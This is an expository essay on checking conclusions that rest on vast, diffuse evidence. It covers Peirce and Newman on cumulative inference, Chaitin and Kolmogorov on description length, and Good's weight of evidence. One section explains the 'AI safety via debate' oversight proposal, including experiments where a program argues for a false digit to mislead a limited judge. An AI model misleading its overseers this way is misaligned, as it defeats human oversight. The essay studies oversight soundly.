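# Incompressible Truths: Checking Claims That Only a Vast Body of Evidence Supports

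## What it means for a conclusion to rest on the whole of its evidence

Some conclusions are well supported by a very large body of evidence taken together, although nobody can point to a single passage, experiment or short chain of steps that supports them. Such conclusions are "incompressible" in the loose sense that nobody has found a way to cut the evidence down to something a person could read in an afternoon. (In its strict sense, the word concerns the shortest computer program that outputs a given string.) These conclusions are hard to check because the person who must accept or reject them can look at only a small part of the evidence. Philosophers wrote about versions of this difficulty in the nineteenth century, and auditors and statisticians work with it daily. More recently, researchers who study the oversight of AI systems have taken it up, because a model's answer can depend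 on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

### Three cases

A casino logs ten thousand spins of a fair roulette wheel, and a clerk copies out the results in order. A reader wants to check that the copy is right. No rule produced the numbers, so the result of spin 4,017 doesn't help predict spin 4,018. After comparing nine thousand entries with the log, the reader has learned something about how careful the clerk was, but nothing about where the ball landed on the other thousand spins.

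Suppose a registry holds the records of a million patients, and its director reports that 501,000 of them recovered. Each record adds one or zero to the total, and the order does not matter. The exact figure depends on all million records. The weaker claim, that more patients recovered than did not, would be false only if at least a thousand of the recorded recoveries were errors.

A program trained on several million chest X-rays might output "probably malignant" for a new image. During training, the examples gradually shifted the program's numerical parameters, which it now uses to compute the verdict. But nobody has written down how any part of that evidence bears on this patient, so there are no entries to compare or add up.

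In each case, the *judge* is the person or limited system that must accept or reject the claim but can examine only a small part of its support. We lay out that support by dividing the claim into sub-claims, and dividing those again, until the judge can decide each end point directly. This produces an *argument tree*, and each end point is an *item*, such as one spin, one record or one small question. The tree for the roulette list has a single level with ten thousand branches. The registry's tree could divide the claim by region, then by hospital, then by patient. Nobody starts with a tree for the X-ray verdict.

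Support is *diffuse* when no small part of the evidence makes the conclusion likely. A large body of evidence does not always give diffuse support. If 900,000 of the million patients had recovered, a hundred records drawn at random would show about ninety recoveries and leave no reasonable doubt that most patients had recovered. If 501,000 had recovered, a hundred random records would show about fifty recoveries, give or take five, and a judge who read them would know hardly more than before about whether most patients had recovered.

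### The cable and the polygon

In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), the American logician Charles S. Peirce criticized Descartes for replacing the many-sided argumentation of the Middle Ages with a single thread of inference, which often depended on premises that are easy to overlook. He thought philosophy should copy the successful sciences and rely more on the number and variety of its arguments than on the force of any one. He wanted its reasoning to form a cable, whose fibres may be very slender as long as they are numerous and closely connected, rather than a chain, which is "no stronger than its weakest link".

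A chain of twenty steps, each of which holds independently with probability 0.95, holds with a probability of only about 0.36. By contrast, suppose ten independent observations are each twice as probable if the conclusion is true as if it is false. Each is weak evidence on its own, but together they favour the conclusion by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, to one.

That "if" matters a great deal, because ten newspapers that copied one dispatch count as only one fibre. Yet Peirce asked for *connected* fibres, and an example from the same essay suggests a way to read him. Someone finds a text in cipher with fewer than 26 different characters. The most frequent makes up about 11 per cent of the text, the next 8½ per cent, and the top four occur at roughly the rates of *e*, *t*, *a* and *s* in English. When the reader substitutes those letters, the remaining characters can take values that make sense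 of the whole text. No single character identifies the key, but they are connected because they all fit the same one, not because one was copied from another. Once somebody has the key, a stranger can try it on a line or two, which is not possible with the registry.

John Henry Newman (1870) took the same thought further in *Informal Inference*, a section of his *Grammar of Assent*. He argued that people become certain about concrete matters through a "cumulation of probabilities" that are independent of one another, "too fine to avail separately", and too many and various to put into syllogisms. His best example is the belief that Great Britain is an island, which everyone there holds without reserve. Asked for reasons, they can say that they learned it in childhood, that all the maps agree, that they have never heard anyone question it, and that countless other facts depend on it. But few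 have met anyone who has sailed all the way round, and Newman asks how they know that they are not all relying on one another's word. He still thought the certainty reasonable, even though people cannot analyse the proof to anyone's satisfaction.

Newman borrowed a picture from Newton to describe how such evidence relates to its conclusion. A regular polygon drawn inside a circle comes closer to the circle as it gains sides, but never coincides with it. Converging probabilities approach a proof in the same way. Meszaros (2014) explains that informal inference, unlike deduction, points to its conclusion but does not entail it.

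Newman wrote that the mind responds to a body of proof that it "recognizes only as a body", and that since people weigh the parts differently, what is a proof to one of them need not be a proof to the next. Newman Review's *Newman Probability and Truth* explains that he relied on a distinction between certainty, which belongs to propositions that formal reasoning has reached, and certitude, which is a habit of mind. A judge cannot inspect a habit of mind. Newman's own counterexamples include a statesman of his day who was said to have thought Demerara was an island, and the belief, taken for granted for centuries, that the sun went round the earth. Those impressions presumably felt much like the sound one that Great Britain is an island. So Newman describes well how diffuse support produces conviction, but he gives very little help to a second person who wants to know whether the conviction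 is right.

### Reading one path of the tree

Newman tells of a judge who advised a friend, newly appointed to important duties, to lay down the law boldly and never give his reasons, since the decision would probably be right and the reasons were sure to be unsatisfactory. People who supervise a trained model often get its decisions in the same way, without the reasons. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way for them to get something better than the decision alone.

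"AI Safety via Debate" describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Asked where the judge should go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The beaches, the weather in February and the case for Hawaii never come up, because each debater has to answer the other's strongest objection, and one who changes the subject loses. The full reason for the right answer is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge reads only one path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the tree, much as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about which opening moves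 were good.

The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for any given setting. When the claim is a total over many items, the reason this might hold is clear. Their example is counting primes, illustrated here with small numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Alice states this total and adds that 41,538 of them lie below 500,000, leaving 36,960 in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob names it. Alice splits that half and Bob chooses again. After about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge, who until then has only done addition, tests whether it is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob could not win.

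The same method works for long sequential arguments. One debater states the conclusion of the first half, and the other says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with that half until the dispute concerns a single step.

All this depends on Bob, because a transcript in which one side wins is evidence for that side's answer only if the other side was raising the relevant criticisms. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, made this point in a 2021 conversation with the podcast host Daniel Filan. She also distinguished the game tree, which contains every reply the debaters could make, from the argument tree, which contains the claims that support the answer. A debate follows one path through the game tree to test the argument tree.

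Irving and colleagues tested the idea using an image classifier as the judge, trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen non-zero pixels. Given random pixels, it identified the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate version, two programs had access to the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing genuine pixels until six were showing. The honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. When the program arguing for the false digit did not have to commit to one in advance, the honest program's win rate with six pixels dropped to 74.4 per cent.

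This result is encouraging about limited judges, but less so about diffuse support. With six random pixels, the classifier was already right nearly six times in ten, compared with one in ten for a blind guess, so the evidence for a digit's identity is not spread thinly across the image. In a registry with 501,000 recoveries in a million, no six records would be much help to a judge. Halving avoids this problem because recoveries can be added up, but Irving and colleagues were unsure whether debate would give the right result when lines of evidence combine in more complicated ways.

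That doubt matters in practice for learned judgments. Suppose someone has a file of past forecasting questions with their outcomes, and wants forecasts for the coming years. If the file is short, a person can read it, draw the lessons and make the forecasts. By 2020 researchers on AI oversight were asking what to do when the dataset holds billions of examples and the person has time to read only a few pages. One can fit a model to the data directly, but the model will then generalise to new cases by whatever rule its training favours, which may not be how a sensible person who had absorbed all the data would generalise. One proposed remedy is to distil the lessons into a text that people can read. Barnes, talking to Filan, described the same gap in debate, which suits explicit, step-by-step reasoning but is poorly suited to the claim that a rule of thumb has worked on all the training data.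 The judge would have to go through the training data to check that claim, and could not do so every time such a question arose.

### Four meanings of "a checkable argument"

When someone says that a conclusion reduces to an argument a limited judge can check, they may have any of four things in mind.

Some claims have a short, self-contained proof. To show that 1,000,001 is composite, for example, it is enough to multiply 101 by 9,901. A judge can check the whole argument without trusting anyone. In complexity theory, NP is the class of problems whose answers come with a proof of this sort that can be checked efficiently. Irving and colleagues compare this with debate, where the same efficient judge could settle any question in PSPACE if the debaters were perfect. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists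 believe it is much larger than NP, and it includes exact counts over enormous collections. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach so far.

When the argument is a tree and the judge reads only one path through it, the full argument may be far too long for anyone to read. The judge must be able to decide whether the item at the end of the path is true, and to follow the rule by which sub-claims combine. There must also be an opponent able and willing to steer the path towards a flaw if there is one, because otherwise a true item at the end shows only that this item is true.

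**A spot check with a bounded chance of error.** The judge can check a sample of the evidence without an opponent if she accepts a risk of error, which she can calculate. Peirce gives the example of estimating the proportions of black and white beans in a bag from several handfuls. If one entry in a hundred of the roulette list is wrong, 300 entries picked at random will miss every error with a probability of about 5 per cent. If only one entry in the ten thousand is wrong, a sample of 300 will miss it 97 per cent of the time. A spot check can therefore support the claim that nearly all the entries are right, but it is close to useless for showing that all of them are. The judge must also choose the entries herself or have them chosen at random, because someone else could leave out unfavourable ones. Peirce imagines a cholera patient who recovers after bleeding, which is some evidence for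 the treatment until one learns that the physician had kept quiet about a hundred other trials.

**Trust in a tested source.** Newman said that to judge whether Greece's defiance of Turkey would bring on a European war, he would go by his own half-remembered experience or, if he had none, by that of people who did. A judge who relies on others in this way checks how often the source has been right before and examines none of the evidence for the conclusion. The source's record supports the new verdict only to the extent that the new case resembles the old ones.

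## Finding out whether a fact has a shorter description

A program of a few lines can print the first ten thousand digits of pi, even though they look as patternless as the ten thousand spins in the casino's log. A judge who understands the program can therefore check a claim about the digits without a printed table. Nobody has a similarly short program that prints the spins. When a conclusion seems to need all of its evidence, it is worth first checking whether something much shorter would reproduce that evidence.

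Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, traces the idea to Leibniz, who in 1686 imagined someone spotting a sheet of paper with ink at random. Some equation always passes through all the spots, so finding one shows that they obey a law only if that equation is simple. Gregory Chaitin, a mathematician who helped found the modern theory, measures simplicity by the size of computer programs. On his account, a scientific theory is a program that outputs the data, and it explains them only if it is shorter than they are.

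### Measuring a description in bits

The *description length* of a string, which mathematicians usually call its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the string and then stops. Chaitin's *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (1974) gives the example of a million copies of the pattern 000101. The full string has six million bits, but a program for it needs only the pattern, the number of copies and an instruction to repeat. A string's description length is never much greater than its own length, because a program can always contain the whole string and print it. A string is *incompressible* if no program that outputs it is appreciably shorter than the string itself.

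The figure depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Chaitin measures program length on a universal computer, which can simulate any other computer if given the right instructions. If those instructions take 50,000 bits, then every program for the other computer has an equivalent on the universal one that is at most 50,000 bits longer, whatever string it prints. That difference hardly matters for a string of a billion bits, but it is far larger than a string of a hundred bits, and anyone can invent a language in which a chosen short string has a one-bit name. In *On the intelligibility of the universe* (2002), Chaitin concedes that it is debatable whether the choice of language matters as little as the theory assumes, and that the theory ignores running time, so the shortest program may take an astronomical time to finish.

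### Why most strings have no shorter description

Chaitin (1975) explains why a random string can't be defined as one that came from a random process. Twenty coin tosses can give any of about a million series, and one with an obvious pattern is exactly as probable as any other. But a random process rarely produces a string with a short description, and we can work out how rarely by simple counting.

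There are 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits. Shortening one of them by more than k bits means finding a program of fewer than n − k bits that prints it. There are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>n−k−1</sup> = 2<sup>n−k</sup> − 1 programs that short, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2<sup>k</sup> can be shortened by more than k bits. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million, however long the strings are.

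On a wheel with 37 pockets, each spin takes about 5.2 bits to record, so the casino's log takes about 52,000 bits. If the wheel was fair, there is less than a one-in-a-million chance that any program more than 20 bits shorter than this prints the log. The reader's confidence in this comes from knowing how a roulette wheel works, and could not come from the log alone. Hospital records, accounts and photographs are not random in the way that a fair wheel's spins are, and most such data can be partly compressed, into a pattern plus a remainder that looks like noise.

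### What a compressor can prove

When a file compressor shrinks a file to a tenth of its size, this proves that the file is compressible. The judge can check the result without trusting whoever found the short version. She runs the decompressor and compares the output with the original. If they match, the original's description length is at most the combined size of the compressed file and the decompressor.

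If the compressor fails, she has learned very little. Ordinary compressors exploit repeated passages and unequal frequencies, so they would save nothing on a million binary digits of pi, even though a short program can generate them. They would also save nothing on a file of zeros encrypted with a good program, although that program and its key would reproduce every bit.

The difficulty remains even with unlimited computing time. One could run all possible programs side by side and note the shortest that has printed the string so far. As *Are random axioms useful?* (2011) explains, this gives an upper bound on the description length that falls over time. The bound eventually reaches the true value, but one can't tell when, because some shorter programs will still be running and there is no general way to determine whether any of them will ever print the string.

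In the early 1970s Chaitin showed that a mathematical proof can rarely rule out a shorter description. Suppose a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules with a mechanical test for valid proofs, proves only true statements. A program could go through all possible proofs in the theory until it finds one showing that some string has a description length above a million bits, and then print that string. The program has to contain the rules of the theory, a search routine and the number one million, which might take 20,000 bits in all. If the search succeeded, a program of 20,000 bits would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The search therefore never succeeds, and the theory cannot prove, for any specific string, that its description length exceeds a million bits, although nearly every string of two million bits has that property.

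The judge can still have excellent reasons to believe a claim she can't prove. In *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013) consider someone who tosses a coin n times and then asserts that the resulting string has no description shorter than n − 1000 bits. The chance that this is false is below 2<sup>−1000</sup>. If n is large, the assertion also can't be proved, so one could adopt it as a new axiom and be practically certain that it is true.

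Bienvenu and colleagues found that such axioms don't make any new interesting theorems provable. If a statement chosen in advance becomes provable with a probability greater than the total risk of adopting a false axiom, then it was already provable without the random axioms. This is because when enough of the possible axioms each imply the statement, at least one of them must be true, so an ordinary proof can go through them case by case. But the number of cases can be exponentially large, and unless NP equals PSPACE, some proofs that use random axioms have no ordinary counterpart of comparable length. A judge who accepts a tiny, known risk of error may therefore need only a far shorter argument, as in a spot check.

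### Omega, and facts that are "true for no reason"

Coin tosses are incompressible because they happen by chance. Chaitin wanted to show that pure mathematics contains strings that are just as irregular, even though its definitions leave nothing to chance. He started from the halting problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can solve it.

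Suppose someone picks a program by tossing a coin for each bit, for as long as the computer asks for another. *Omega* is the probability that the program eventually halts:

Ω = Σ 2<sup>−|p|</sup>,

where the sum runs over all programs p that halt and |p| is the number of bits in p. The sum cannot exceed one, because the computer's programs have the property that none is the beginning of another. Chaitin, in *The Limits of Reason*, works through a toy computer with only three halting programs: 110, 11100 and 11110. Its Omega is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16, or 0.0011 in binary.

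For a universal computer, nobody can calculate Omega to arbitrary accuracy, because its first N bits would settle the halting problem for every program of up to N bits. One would run all programs side by side and add 1/2<sup>K</sup> to a running total whenever a program of K bits stopped. Once the total reached the number given by the first N bits of Omega, any program of up to N bits that was still running would run for ever, because if it stopped, it would carry the total past Omega.

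Because these N bits answer so many questions, they have no description appreciably shorter than N bits. Proofs have a similar limit. Chaitin (2002) showed, for one particular computer, that if an N-bit program can generate all the theorems of a theory, the theory determines at most N + 15,328 bits of Omega. Leibniz held that whatever is true is true for a reason, and mathematicians act on this belief when they insist on proofs. Chaitin considers the bits of Omega an exception. He calls them "true for no reason", meaning no reason simpler than the bits themselves, and essentially the only way to establish them is to assume them.

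The Finnish philosopher Panu Raatikainen thinks the phrase "true for no reason" is too strong. Writing to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, in *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, Raatikainen observed that many simple and beautiful theorems follow only from axioms more complex than they are. By Chaitin's definition these too would be true for no reason, which is absurd. The phrase is also misleading about single bits, because only a long run of bits, taken together, has no shorter basis. If the 99th bit of Omega is 0, one can add that fact to a theory as an axiom, which lengthens the theory by a few dozen bits.

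### Does the theorem measure the strength of a theory?

*Gödel's Theorem and Information* (Chaitin, 1982) generalizes Chaitin's results into a rule that a theorem containing more information than a set of axioms cannot follow from them. Nobody, he wrote, can get a "twenty-pound theorem" out of ten pounds of axioms. If this is right, the number of bits in a theory's axioms measures its power, and the highest description length it can prove is a sign of that power.

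Logicians objected to both parts of this claim. In *Algorithmic information theory* (1989), van Lambalgen argued that infinitely many theories of increasing strength lie between Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) and the usual axioms of set theory, and that they all have the same limit on provable description length. He added that nobody knew whether the limit for set theory was higher than the limit for arithmetic.

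Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, went further, arguing that a more complex theory can be much weaker than a simpler one. A huge, patternless collection of axioms of the form n = n is enormously complex, but all of them follow from the one short axiom that everything equals itself. That axiom implies n = n for numbers of any complexity, so very simple axioms can have very complex consequences if both are measured by their wording. Raatikainen thinks the slogan about pounds confuses how complex a sentence is with how much complexity it attributes to something else. For example, the sentence "this program's output has a description length above a billion" is short, but it attributes great complexity to the output.

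He also showed how much the limit depends on the way programs are numbered. In his version of the theory, a string's complexity is the number of the first program that prints it. He could renumber the programs so that number zero went to the one that searches a chosen formal theory for proofs that a string has high complexity. That formal theory then cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above zero, and this holds for full set theory as well as for the weakest arithmetic.

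Raatikainen granted that such numberings are bizarre, so he also looked for what determines the limit under an ordinary one. He found that it depends on the first program in the list that never halts but that the theory cannot prove never halts. Adding a finite list of facts about non-halting programs to a very weak arithmetic can raise its limit above that of second-order arithmetic, in which mathematicians can carry out all ordinary mathematics. But the expanded theory can still prove hardly any ordinary mathematics. The logician Torkel Franzén, in a 2005 book on the uses and abuses of Gödel's theorem, was also unpersuaded by Chaitin's reading.

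These objections seem decisive against using the complexity of a theory's axioms to measure its strength. The best defence of Chaitin is that complexity still limits what a theory can prove, even though complex axioms may be useless. If N bits are enough to generate a theory's theorems, the theory cannot prove that any particular string's shortest description is much longer than N bits, or determine much more than N bits of Omega. Renumbering the programs changes the constant hidden in "much", but the limit remains.

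A bolder reply uses later results by Bienvenu and colleagues, who compared axioms of the form "the description length of x exceeds n". All the true statements at level n together cannot prove any such statement at a level a fixed number of bits higher. Yet for each n, the axiom for a single well-chosen string proves nearly all the true statements at that level and below. So for statements of this kind, more complexity does bring more power. But the choice of string is critical, because one can add such axioms for most strings of every length and still have a weak theory. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, judged this defence more promising than earlier ones but still a failure. He suggested a more modest reading, in which the theorem shows that adopting a strong definition of randomness means losing the ability to certify that anything meets it.

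### How long a proof has to be

The ceiling is enough to determine whether a short proof can replace a long mathematical answer. Let x be an n-bit string that a definition fixes completely, such as the first n bits of Omega. The judge uses a checker, a c-bit program that reads a candidate string and a supposed proof and always answers yes or no. The checker is sound, meaning it never accepts a string other than x.

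Suppose it accepts some proof of x that is m bits long. Then a program containing the checker and this proof can try every string in turn and print the first one that the checker accepts, which has to be x. Checker and proof together therefore describe x:

description length of x ≤ c + m + a small constant.

If x is incompressible, the left side is about n, so the proof needs at least about n − c bits. If the answer is ten million bits long and the checker is one million, the proof needs at least about nine million bits, which must be read in addition to the answer.

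The argument goes further if the program searches for the proof as well, instead of containing it. If the checker accepts some proof of x, however long, a search through all pairs of strings and proofs will eventually find it. The checker and a short search routine then describe x. So if x is incompressible and much longer than the checker, the checker cannot accept a proof of x of any length. The judge can accept x only by trusting something else, such as additional axioms, and by the same reasoning those axioms must contain about n − c bits. Chaitin remarked early on that one sometimes gets out of a set of axioms only what one puts in, which is exactly right in this setting.

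The casino's list is different because the judge can open the log. A checker with access to the log needs no proof, since it can compare the two line by line. The inequality still holds if the printing program has the same access, but then the instruction "copy the log" describes the list in a few dozen bits, so the inequality no longer requires a long proof. The relevant measure is the conditional description length, which Bienvenu and colleagues define as the length of the shortest program that turns one given string into another. From the log to a faithful copy, it is close to zero no matter how the ball fell. The judge still has to look up entries in the log, but the written argument can be very short.

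### Short descriptions that are hard to use

A string can therefore be easy to check without having a short description. A list of a million votes, each for or against, may well be incompressible, yet an official can check any entry against its paper ballot. A string can also have a short description and be hard to check, as in an example from Chaitin.

A string of a million bits can record whether each of a million programs ever halts. Anyone who has the programs can recover the whole string from the number that halt, which is between zero and a million and so fits into 20 bits. They run all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, and conclude that the rest never will.

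The trouble is that no formula can predict how long the slowest of the halting programs will take. Such a formula would solve the halting problem, because we could run each program for the predicted time and conclude that any still running would never halt. One of the million programs might search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture in number theory, and halt only if it finds one. The 20-bit count would then be enough in principle to settle the conjecture, but nobody could carry out the computation.

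The count also doesn't prove the verdicts. If it is one too high, the run never ends, and the judge can't tell this from a run that needs another century. If it is one too low, the run stops early and classes a program that halts as one that never does, with no sign of an error. For each program that halts, someone could tell the judge how many steps it takes, and she could check this by running the program for that long. For the others, she would need separate proofs that they never halt, and some of those proofs may not exist.

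Mathematicians make a milder version of this exchange all the time. Someone who has found many regularities among the whole numbers by experiment can assume each one separately, which leaves a lot to remember but nothing to derive, or look for a few principles that imply them all. Chaitin's 1974 paper recommends the second approach where possible, since fewer assumptions are safer, but notes that it requires longer proofs.

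### One answer and many

No single yes-or-no answer is incompressible, however much evidence it took to reach. The claim that more patients in the registry recovered than did not is either true or false, and a program that prints either answer takes only a few bits. The same holds for the Riemann hypothesis and for the verdict on a chest X-ray. Even the director's exact figure of 501,000 fits into 20 bits. For answers this short, the lower bound on the length of a proof gives no information.

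Only long answers, or large families of short ones, can be incompressible in the strict sense. The full list of which patients recovered may be incompressible. So may a table of a million strangers' birthdays, and a language model that had to reproduce it would need to store about eight and a half bits for each person. A description of a family of verdicts can also be of little help. The X-ray program, for instance, describes all the verdicts it will ever give, since anyone with the program and the images can reproduce them. But the program may be hundreds of millions of bits long, and it gives no reason to think the verdicts are correct.

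The registry's claim is hard to check because the judge has to work out the answer from a million records, even though the answer itself is only one bit long. A shorter description would help her only if it replaced the records and still led to the same answer.

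## Reducing a mass of evidence to a summary

Suppose someone claims, before a coin has ever been tossed, that it lands heads with probability 0.503. A million tosses then give 503,000 heads and 497,000 tails. Each toss is weak evidence on its own, and few people would read the whole record carefully. But the record favours the claim over a fair coin by about 66 million to one, and a judge can work this out from the number of heads alone.

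### How weak evidence adds up

A head has a probability of 0.503 if the claim is true and 0.5 if the coin is fair, so each head multiplies the odds on the claim by 0.503/0.5 = 1.006. Each tail multiplies them by 0.497/0.5 = 0.994. A single toss therefore changes the odds by only 0.6 per cent.

Multiplying a million factors is awkward, but we can add their logarithms instead. The *weight of evidence* that an observation provides for a hypothesis is

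W = log [P(observation | hypothesis) / P(observation | rival hypothesis)].

Good's *Weight of Evidence* states the basic rule that the final log-odds are the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence. In natural logarithms, a head adds 0.005982 and a tail subtracts 0.006018. The heads therefore contribute 3,008.98 units in favour of the claim and the tails 2,990.98 against it. Nearly all of this cancels, leaving 18 units in favour, which multiply the odds by e<sup>18</sup>, or about 66 million. A judge who had put the odds at a million to one against the claim should now put them at about 66 to one in favour.

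The codebreaking team at Bletchley Park, which included Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, scored hypotheses this way during the Second World War. Turing's unit was the ban, a factor of ten in the odds. Good thought a deciban, a tenth of a ban, was about the smallest weight of evidence that people could perceive. One toss of this coin provides about a fortieth of a deciban, so someone reading the record toss by toss would notice nothing, although the total is 78 decibans.

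The weights can be added only if the tosses are independent under each hypothesis taken separately. According to Good, this usually requires both hypotheses to specify the probabilities completely. The hypothesis that the coin has some unknown bias doesn't do this. Under it, the tosses aren't independent, because a surplus of heads so far makes a bias towards heads more likely, which makes another head more likely. The sum can also be badly wrong if many entries share a source of error.

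The evidence for the bias is spread thinly across the tosses. If the coin really has the claimed bias, 10,000 of the tosses should yield about 0.18 units in its favour, but chance typically shifts a total over that many tosses by 0.6 in either direction. A judge who read only those tosses would have nearly a four in ten chance of finding that they favoured a fair coin. The total evidence also falls quickly as the surplus of heads shrinks. With 501,000 heads, the same as the number of recoveries in the registry, the record would favour a bias of 0.501 over a fair coin by only about seven to one.

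### The same weight in bits

The total has a second meaning, which connects it with description length. Given a model that assigns probabilities to records, the best code takes log<sub>2</sub>(1/P) bits for a record of probability P. If the coin is fair, every record of a million tosses is equally probable and takes a million bits. Under the biased model, a head takes 0.9914 bits and a tail 1.0087, which comes to 999,974 bits for this record. (No code can spend a fraction of a bit on one toss, but a code that treats the record as a whole can get within a bit or two of the total.)

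The biased model therefore saves 26 bits, or about 18 natural units. 2<sup>26</sup> is about 67 million and e<sup>18</sup> is about 66 million, and the small difference comes from rounding. The two figures have to agree because the difference between the code lengths is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. So we can measure the support for a pattern by how much assuming it shortens the encoded data.

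Shortening a million-bit record by 26 bits saves only about one bit in every 38,500. But the weight of evidence depends on the number of bits saved, not the proportion. A fair coin has at most one chance in 67 million of producing a record that a code chosen beforehand shortens by 26 bits. This follows from the kind of counting that limits how many strings have short programs. A record of a million bits can therefore be almost incompressible and still settle a question about the coin.

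"Chosen beforehand" is essential. If nobody had named a bias in advance, a judge could still set the model's bias to the observed 0.503, but anyone decoding the record would then need that figure too. Chance scatters the proportion of heads in a million tosses by about 0.0005, so there is little point in stating the bias more precisely than to the nearest thousandth. That leaves about a thousand possible values, and naming one takes 10 bits. In general, each number fitted to n observations takes about ½ log<sub>2</sub> n bits to state. Subtracting the 10 bits leaves a saving of 16 bits, or about 65,000 to one. Someone who had also tried a thousand different kinds of pattern, such as a surplus of heads on every third toss, should subtract roughly another 10 bits for saying which kind had worked.

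### What the count leaves out

The judge did not need to know the order of the tosses to find the weight of evidence. If the probability of heads is p, every record with k heads in n tosses has probability p<sup>k</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary that keeps everything in the data that bears on the unknown quantity in a given statistical model. Formally, once we know the summary, the probabilities of the possible full records no longer depend on the unknown quantity. Good equivalently defines it as a summary that provides the same weight of evidence as the full data for every pair of hypotheses under consideration. He suggested this as a reading of "the whole truth and nothing but the truth", adding that a court can only ask for an approximation.

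The count of heads, like the registry's total, fits into 20 bits. Reconstructing the record would take another 999,964 bits to specify which of the possible arrangements of 503,000 heads occurred, but those bits add no evidence about the bias.

The order of the tosses matters to someone who doubts the model. Suppose all the heads came first and all the tails afterwards. The count would be the same, and so would the ratio of 66 million to one, but nobody would still believe that the tosses were independent with a constant bias. If the judge wants to allow for a coin that tends to repeat its last result, she needs to know how often a head followed a head, a head followed a tail, and so on. Sufficiency always depends on a model, and a summary sufficient under one model may leave out the evidence against that model. Whoever reduces a mass of records to a total should therefore keep the records,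 or at least test the model on them first.

### When a summary of fixed size exists

For coin tosses, one count is enough whether there are a thousand tosses or a billion, although a larger count takes a few more bits to write down. In the 1930s Georges Darmois, Edwin Pitman and Bernard Koopman each worked out which other models have this convenient property. According to the Pitman-Koopman-Darmois theorem, they are essentially the *exponential families*, whose probabilities have the form

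p(x | θ) = h(x) exp[η(θ)·t(x) − A(θ)],

where x is one observation, θ the unknown quantity, and t(x) a fixed list of numbers computed from x. It is easy to see why this form works. Multiplying the probabilities of independent observations adds their exponents, so the data affect the comparison between values of θ only through the sum of the t(x). For a coin, t(x) is one for a head and zero for a tail, and the sum is the count. For the normal distribution, it is enough to keep the number of observations, their sum and the sum of their squares.

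*Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) explains the theorem's surprising converse, that outside the exponential families any sufficient statistic needs more and more numbers as the sample grows. For example, suppose a lighthouse off a straight coast sends out flashes in random directions, and detectors record where each flash reaches the shore. To locate the lighthouse along the coast without losing any information, one has to keep every position and can discard only the order in which the flashes arrived. Averaging the positions doesn't help, because the average of a million flashes is no more accurate than a single flash.

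For the theorem to apply, the observations must be independent and come from the same distribution, the probabilities and the summary must vary smoothly, and the range of possible values must not depend on the unknown quantity. The smoothness condition rules out tricks such as packing a thousand measurements into the digits of one number. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that Jeffreys omitted the condition on the range when he stated the theorem in his classic treatise, which made half of the theorem false. For example, if a machine draws numbers evenly between zero and an unknown limit, the largest number drawn is sufficient however many there are, but this model is not an exponential family.

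The theorem also applies only to summaries that lose no information. In the lighthouse example, the middle position alone keeps about 81 per cent of the information in a large sample. A judge may accept that loss to get a one-number summary.

### Splitting a record into model and remainder

Sufficient statistics require someone to supply a model first. Often the judge wants to know whether there is any model that makes a mass of data manageable. A *two-part description* consists of a model and whatever else is needed to recover the data from it, and its length is

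L(model) + log<sub>2</sub> [1 / P(data | model)].

The principle of minimum description length recommends the model with the smallest total. A more elaborate model takes more bits to describe, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than that in describing the data. For the coin, the count takes 20 bits and the arrangement takes 999,964. The total of 999,984 is 16 bits less than the plain record, the same saving as from fitting the bias.

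In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to follow this trade-off for a single string without assuming that it came from a random process. His models are finite sets of strings. For each limit on the description length of the set, one looks for the smallest set within that limit that contains the data. The *structure function* gives the logarithm of its size, which is the number of bits needed to pick out the data from the rest of the set:

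h(α) = min { log<sub>2</sub> |S| : the data belong to S, and S has a description of at most α bits }.

If the model may contain almost no information, the best set for the coin record is the set of all strings of a million bits, so the function starts at a million. A model of about 20 bits can specify the set of strings with exactly 503,000 heads, which lowers the function by 36 to 999,964. If the record has no other pattern, each bit added to the model shortens the remainder by only one bit, as stating the result of the first toss would. The useful part of the description therefore ends at about 20 bits. For an individual string, the shortest model that captures all the regularity serves as a sufficient statistic.

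But some strings have no useful short summary. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that every graph meeting some obvious constraints is the structure function of some data. So some million-bit strings have a description half that long, yet no model of, say, 400,000 bits achieves any real saving on them. All the compression comes at once, when the model is nearly as long as the string's shortest description. Kolmogorov had already suggested that such strings exist, and *Algorithmic Statistics* calls them "absolutely non-stochastic objects". The judge can't begin with a rough summary of such a string and refine it.

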